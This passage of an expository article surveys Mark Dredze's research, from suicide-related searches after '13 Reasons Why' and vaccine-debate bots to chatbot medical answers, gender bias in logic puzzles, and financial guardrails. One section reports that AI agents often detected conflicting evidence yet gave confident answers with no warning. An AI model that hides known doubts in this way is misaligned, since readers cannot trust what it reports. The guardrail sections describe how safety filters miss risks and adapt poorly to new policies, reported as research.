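John Ayers, a public health researcher then at San Diego State University, applied the same approach to web searches. In 2017 he, Dredze and three others published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of the Netflix series "13 Reasons Why", in which a teenage girl kills herself. Official flu figures arrive within weeks, but national death statistics take far longer, so the team had no reference standard and used a forecast instead. They projected the trend in US Google searches containing the word "suicide" from 15 January to 30 March, then compared the forecast with actual searches in the 19 days after the series appeared on 31 March. They stopped at 18 April because the widely reported suicide of an American athlete the next day would have distorted the result.

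Searches about suicide were 19% higher than forecast, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 24%. Searches for suicide prevention rose by 23% and for a suicide hotline by 12%, but searches for how to commit suicide rose by 26%. In San Diego State University's *Netflix's '13 Reasons Why' Linked to Suicidal Thoughts* (2017), Dredze put the increase at 900,000 to 1.5 million searches. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so that range also depends on an outside estimate of how many searches Americans make.

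Ayers went further in the same release, saying that the series might have inspired many people to act on suicidal thoughts by looking up methods. The data cannot establish that, because someone who types such a phrase may be in danger, or may be a worried parent or a viewer curious about the plot. Ayers did say it was unclear whether any of the searches had led to a death, and pointed to earlier research in which searches for methods and actual suicides rose together. The National Elf Service, a website on which clinicians appraise new research, cited a report that about a quarter of young people who died by suicide had searched for related terms shortly beforehand. The share of searchers who go on to harm themselves must be far smaller.

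Studies of deaths came two years later. Jeffrey Bridge, of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, and others found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose above their forecast after the release, but only among boys. Daniel Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, questioned whether the series was the cause. Suicide among young people had been rising since 2008, and rose particularly sharply among young men in 2017. After removing the trend, Romer still found an increase among boys in April, but it was no larger than the increase in March, and almost all of March came before the release. The April increase among girls, whom a story about a girl might be expected to affect more, was small and not statistically significant.

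Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) answered in *Formal Comment* that their models already allowed for trends and seasons, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that Netflix was showing trailers to young people throughout March. They also cited a separate study by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and others, which included people up to age 19 and found increases in both sexes. Romer replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that contagion researchers would not expect a trailer to have as much effect as the show.

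The search study partly supports Romer on this point, because its baseline included March and searches still jumped after the release. But searches and deaths don't necessarily rise and fall together, and monthly national totals are too coarse to resolve the question. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies published by January 2023, found both harmful and helpful associations, but methodological limitations prevented a causal conclusion.

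Netflix cut the suicide scene in July 2019. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), the company said it had been mindful of the continuing debate and had acted on the advice of medical experts, including Christine Moutier of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. The foundation gave a similar account in its *Statement from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention* (2019). The search study was part of that debate, but Netflix did not give it as a reason.

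### Bots and trolls in the vaccine debate

Dredze shared a writing award for *Weaponized Health Communication*, a 2018 paper led by Broniatowski and published in the *American Journal of Public Health*. The team collected about 1.8 million tweets on vaccines from July 2014 to September 2017. They compared ordinary users with accounts that others had identified as bots, which post automatically, or as Russian trolls, who pose as ordinary users to stir up arguments.

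Russian trolls, sophisticated bots and accounts that spread spam or malicious software tweeted about vaccines at higher rates than average users. The spam accounts tended to oppose vaccination, while the trolls argued both sides. Of 253 tweets with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, which the team linked to the trolls, 43% favoured vaccines and 38% opposed them. The researchers inferred that the trolls aimed to create discord, and warned that a debate that looks evenly balanced can make people doubt a scientific consensus.

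The 2018 study did not measure who saw the tweets, and accounts that post often do not necessarily have large audiences. Adam Dunn and others measured potential exposure in a 2020 paper in the same journal, following about 53,000 active US Twitter users from 2017 to 2019. The median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines over the three years, of which 27 were critical of vaccines and none came from bots. Dunn's team did not measure exposure to trolls, who are people, and the median is a poor guide to what the small group of users with feeds full of anti-vaccine material saw. But bots were a negligible source of vaccine information for most users, contrary to the impression given by alarming headlines about the 2018 study.

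### Mental health signals

Dredze's mental health studies needed individual users' histories rather than a national total. With Glen Coppersmith and Craig Harman, he found people who had stated on Twitter that they had a diagnosis such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and trained classifiers to distinguish their other tweets from those of a comparison group. In 2016 he and Coppersmith worked with Munmun De Choudhury, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, on a study of Reddit users who wrote about mental health. Those who later posted in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts tended to have earlier posts that were more self-focused, more hopeless and less engaged with other users. The reference standards in these studies are weaker than the CDC's, because a public statement is not a medical record, people who announce a diagnosis may differ from those who keep it private,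 and some people who think about suicide never post about it.

### Who is missing, consent and access

In 2015 Dredze, Broniatowski and Karen Hilyard published an article headlined "Survey research can't capture everyone's opinion – but Twitter can", according to George Washington University's *Dr. Broniatowski mentioned in The Conversation* (2015). Twitter can't capture everyone's opinion either, because older people and young children, who are most vulnerable to flu, are scarce on it. The flu system also processed only English tweets and could locate only 22% of tweets. In New York it identified 4,800 infection tweets in eight months, or about 140 a week, so a much smaller city would have had too few to count reliably. These gaps matter less for tracking the direction of a national trend than for estimating how many people are ill.

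The Johns Hopkins review board exempted the 2014 topic study from full ethical review because the tweets were public. Dredze and Paul did not collect users' identities for the 2011 study, according to Quality Digest's *Tracking Public Health Trends from Twitter Messages* (2011). However, Privacy International's *Twitter gives social scientists rich research opportunities* points out that few users read the terms of service and many do not realise that researchers can study their tweets without asking. This lack of consent is a stronger objection to the mental health work, in which the program guesses at one person's illness, than to a weekly flu count. Paul and Dredze discussed such concerns, along with the methods, in their 2017 book *Social Monitoring for Public Health*.

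The flu system depended on two streams of tweets that Twitter provided for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access, and large collections became too expensive for most academic groups. Search counts remained available. In *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication*, Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024) used them much as the Netflix study had, and found that searches for websites encouraging suicide peaked in the week of a prominent news story about the sites and stayed high for six months.

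Researchers also still use topic models. In *Improving topic modeling performance on social media through semantic relationships* (2025), Xin, Grabowska and colleagues restricted theirs to selected types of medical terms, for much the same reason that Paul and Dredze gave ATAM lists of symptoms and treatments. Dredze's own health research has turned largely to language models, but in 2023 he and Ayers returned to public posts, using patients' questions from a Reddit forum to compare a chatbot's answers with physicians'.

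## Tests of language models in medicine and finance

### ChatGPT and the Reddit physicians

During the COVID-19 pandemic, electronic messages from patients rose about 1.6-fold, and doctors answered many of them after hours. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could draft the replies. Dredze was the third of the study's 11 authors. ChatGPT did not meet US privacy rules for medical records, so the team could not give it real clinic messages. They instead used 195 questions, each answered by a physician in October 2022, from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the volunteers' credentials.

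In December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the team pasted each question into a fresh session. Three raters from a group of five licensed health professionals then read each question with both answers, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the better answer and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality and empathy. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
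|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The raters' preferences don't show which answers were more accurate. One person who had run into a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor about a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician replied with a short list of danger signs, and ChatGPT gave a similar list in a much longer answer. The raters scored the physician's information higher, at 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy. Nobody checked the answers separately for errors or invented facts, and the raters were coauthors of the study.

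The greater length of ChatGPT's answers explains some of the preference for them. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' answers longer than the median, the preference fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. But answers in that quarter could be as short as about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average, so the study cannot show how the two would compare at equal length.

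### Objections and later studies

In a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) objected that the physicians were writing in the style of a social network while ChatGPT used its default style. Telling it to write like a Reddit user would have made the comparison fairer. They also argued that a chatbot can imitate empathy without understanding or feeling anything. That may well be right, but the study measured only how the answers read. Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) published a reply under the same title that November.

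The setting also matters because, as the original paper acknowledged, a physician in a clinic may know the patient and can look at the medical record, and many of the messages that reach a clinic are about appointments, prescriptions or test results. Volunteers answering strangers on Reddit are probably easy to beat.

Later studies fit that suspicion. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* again used Reddit questions, but with newer models. More than 90% of assessors' ratings were favourable for Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in nine of ten areas and for GPT-5's in seven. GPT-5 fell short of that level on empathy, recognising uncertainty and giving references. For replies tagged as physicians', at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, however, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at real-world counselling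 on drug treatment, although their answers were again much shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186. The evaluators also recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so the raters in 2023 may often have known which answer came from the chatbot, even without labels.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers as better and more empathetic. But they gave higher empathy ratings to any answer they believed a physician had written, and the highest to chatbot answers presented as a physician's. Patients may therefore find a chatbot's answers less empathetic if the clinic tells them it uses AI.

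### Dredze's advice to patients

In UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, Dredze suggested using tools like ChatGPT to train doctors in communication, build new safety systems and help patients who rely on messaging for their care. He told Johns Hopkins Medicine in October 2023 that patients sometimes just need to hear that someone is sorry, and that "computers have all the time in the world to make empathetic statements."

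His advice to patients was very different. "You should not go to AI systems for medical advice," he said in *ChatGPT, M.D.?*, a local television report on the study by WMAR. He said that people without medical training cannot tell a reliable answer from a harmful one, however good the answers usually seem. He added that a doctor is accountable for advice in a way that a chatbot is not. The two positions are consistent, because a doctor who edits a draft can catch errors that a patient would miss. Much of his later research is also about finding out when a fluent answer is wrong.

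### Checking medical answers claim by claim

Medical licensing exams are a poor guide to how well language models handle real cases, which are harder than the exams models were already passing. In 2025 Dredze worked with Hanjie Chen and others on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one drawn from difficult cases in *JAMA* and the other from simulated clinical questions. Each question came with an expert's explanation, so the researchers could examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The seven models they tested scored lower on both sets than on earlier benchmarks.

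Patients ask open questions, though, and a long answer can contain both correct and incorrect statements. A common way to check such answers is to have a language model split the text into claims and look for support for each in a trusted source. The share of claims with support is the factuality score. Researchers had mostly tried this on biographies and history, where a sentence such as "She was born in Paris in 1950" splits easily into two facts.

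Medical advice is full of conditions. In the 2023 study, a physician told someone with a lingering cough that if it was worse at night, it might be mild asthma, and an inhaler might help. A careless split of that sentence would give:

- The cough is worse at night.
- The patient has mild asthma.
- An inhaler will help.

The physician said none of these things. The first is a supposition about one patient that no reference book could confirm, and the other two have lost both the condition and the "might". Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedScore*, developed a method that keeps the conditions in the claims. Applied to the same sentence, this approach should give something like:

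- A cough that is worse at night may be a sign of mild asthma.
- An inhaler may help a person whose cough is worse at night.

Huang and colleagues' method extracts claims that a program can look up in a medical source. It extracted up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods, with fewer invented claims and vague references. It also worked on non-medical text without special tuning.

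The final score still changed substantially with the splitting method, the collection of reference texts and the language model used. In 2024, Dredze, Miriam Wanner, Benjamin Van Durme and others had already found that an existing factuality score depended on how a program split the text. A score of 80% for a medical chatbot therefore means little on its own, and is more useful for comparing two chatbots under the same set-up.

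Models can also be bad at judging people's medical claims. In 2026 Dredze, Jen-tse Huang and others tested eight models on 200 short Chinese health videos that contained faulty experiments, bad logic and fabricated claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 71.5 out of 100, while OpenAI's o3 scored 35.2. The models were also susceptible to signs of authority, such as the channel's name.

### Stereotypes in logic puzzles

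Prejudice is harder to check than a medical fact because a biased decision may look reasonable until someone compares it with many others. Direct questions reveal little. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) asked two models questions such as whether a man or a woman was eating the steak. The models declined to answer at least three-quarters of the time, but when they chose, they nearly always followed the stereotype.

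The researchers then hid the same kind of question in logic puzzles, in a test called PRIME. In a simple puzzle, one of Alice and Ben is a doctor and the other is a nurse, and the solver has to work out which is which from clues about things like food and house colours. Each puzzle has three versions. The clues make Alice the nurse in the stereotypical version and the doctor in the anti-stereotypical version, while the neutral version calls the people "Person A" and "Person B". Because all three versions have the same logical structure, a model that solves the stereotypical one but fails the anti-stereotypical one has probably relied on the stereotype. The idea came from Dredze's children, who were obsessed with the Murdle puzzle books.

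The full set has 6,048 puzzles, made up of 504 groups of three in each of four sizes. The score is the number of swaps needed to correct a model's solution. With only two people, a wrong match always takes one swap to fix, so the average score is also an error rate. For puzzles with two people and four categories, these were the error rates in the category that carried the stereotype:

| Model | Neutral | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
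|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 29% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 44% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39% | 23% | 57% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45% | 32% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41% | 23% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models were not very good at the puzzles even in the neutral version, and all five did worse than guessing when the right answer contradicted the stereotype. In categories with no link to gender, such as dinosaurs or the weather, the difference between versions was small and not statistically significant.

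Jahara and colleagues tried two remedies on LLaMA-3.1-70B. Asking it to reason step by step cut the gap between the two gendered versions by an average of 56%. Telling it to be unbiased left the gap unchanged at one puzzle size and widened it at the other three. All the models date from 2024, and current ones usually reason at length before they answer, so the effect may now be smaller. The study covers only binary gender, signaled through common American names.

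### Agents that find conflicting evidence

Many systems now work as agents, in which a language model searches the web, runs programs and takes many steps before answering. Suppose the model produces a figure of 78.4% from memory and then finds a page that gives 71.2%. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents notice such a conflict, look further and, if it remains unresolved, tell the reader, as a careful researcher would. Dredze and Daniel Khashabi, also at Johns Hopkins, were the senior authors.

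They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5, and an Nvidia system with a small model of its own. Some questions came with two passages that contradicted each other. Others were research tasks from the existing benchmarks GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. For these, the team picked questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly from memory.

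Contradictory passages cut accuracy to between 3% and 7% in the four set-ups with results, compared with 39% to 65% when the passages agreed. On the research tasks, some agents were good at detecting conflicts, with Claude Code reaching an F1 of 90% on BrowseComp. But agents that detected a conflict often gave no warning of it in the final answer. Agents expressed some doubt in roughly 38% of their wrong answers where accuracy was low, and in fewer than 10% where it was high.

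The abstract in the conference proceedings states this strongly, describing the most accurate agents as "often the most likely to give overconfident answers". The paper's main text is more cautious, and the data support that. The trend combines results from five set-ups and several quite different benchmarks. Accurate agents also give few wrong answers to check for warnings, and some of the samples were small. Claude Code's 81.8% accuracy on GAIA, for example, has a margin of error of nearly 23 percentage points either way.

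The pattern may stem from how developers score their models, since most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, while a guess may earn a point. Sun and colleagues tested whether it would help to tell the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers that carried a warning rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

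The models can express doubt when asked to, but the measure doesn't show whether that doubt is useful. It counts warnings only on wrong answers, so an agent that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%. A patient with Dredze's problem, who can't tell a reliable answer from a harmful one, needs warnings only on the harmful answers.

### Language models at Bloomberg

Dredze's work for Bloomberg examines similar failures in finance, which has its own documents and rules. It began with a specialised model, BloombergGPT, which he developed in 2023 with Sebastian Gehrmann, David Rosenberg and other colleagues. The model had about 50 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The training collection held 708 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About half of the collection was general text and the rest was financial. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating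 Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) lists news, regulatory filings, press releases, web pages and Bloomberg's own data among the financial sources. The team tested the model on five public financial tasks, 12 internal Bloomberg tasks and 42 general ones.

According to *FinGPT* (2023), which proposes an open competitor, BloombergGPT beat existing models by a substantial margin on financial tasks such as judging a text's sentiment and answering questions. It could also turn plain-English requests into Bloomberg's query language. *FinGPT* puts the training at 650,000 hours of processor time, worth about $2.67 million, and notes that financial models need costly retraining as markets change. Specialised training therefore paid off against the models of early 2023, but general models were improving quickly, and Bloomberg would have had to keep paying to stay ahead.

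Retrieval is a cheaper way to keep a model up to date. The system finds relevant documents and gives them to a general model along with the user's question. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieved documents and found that adding documents can make a model less safe, even when the model is safe on its own and the documents are harmless. A company that tests its model only without retrieval may therefore miss safety problems in the product it sells.

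Companies also use guardrails, which are filters that check a user's request or the model's answer against a usage policy and block whatever the policy forbids. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), another Bloomberg paper that Dredze co-authored, lists risks specific to finance and tests general-purpose guardrails against them. The guardrails missed most of these risks. A filter that looks for hate speech or instructions for violence won't stop a chatbot from recommending a particular share, although that could get a financial firm into serious trouble.

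Guardrails such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma take the policy as part of their input, so in principle a company can solve this by supplying a new one. But Dredze, Minqian Liu, Gehrmann, Rosenberg and two others found in 2026 that these filters overfit the policies they were trained on, and so adapt badly to new ones. Dredze faced much the same difficulty in 2007 with a classifier trained only on book reviews.

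Their solution, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policies during training, which makes memorising them less useful and encourages the model to use the policy it is given. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat existing 8-billion-parameter guardrails on policies it had never seen. The smaller size is a practical advantage because a guardrail may have to check every request and every answer.
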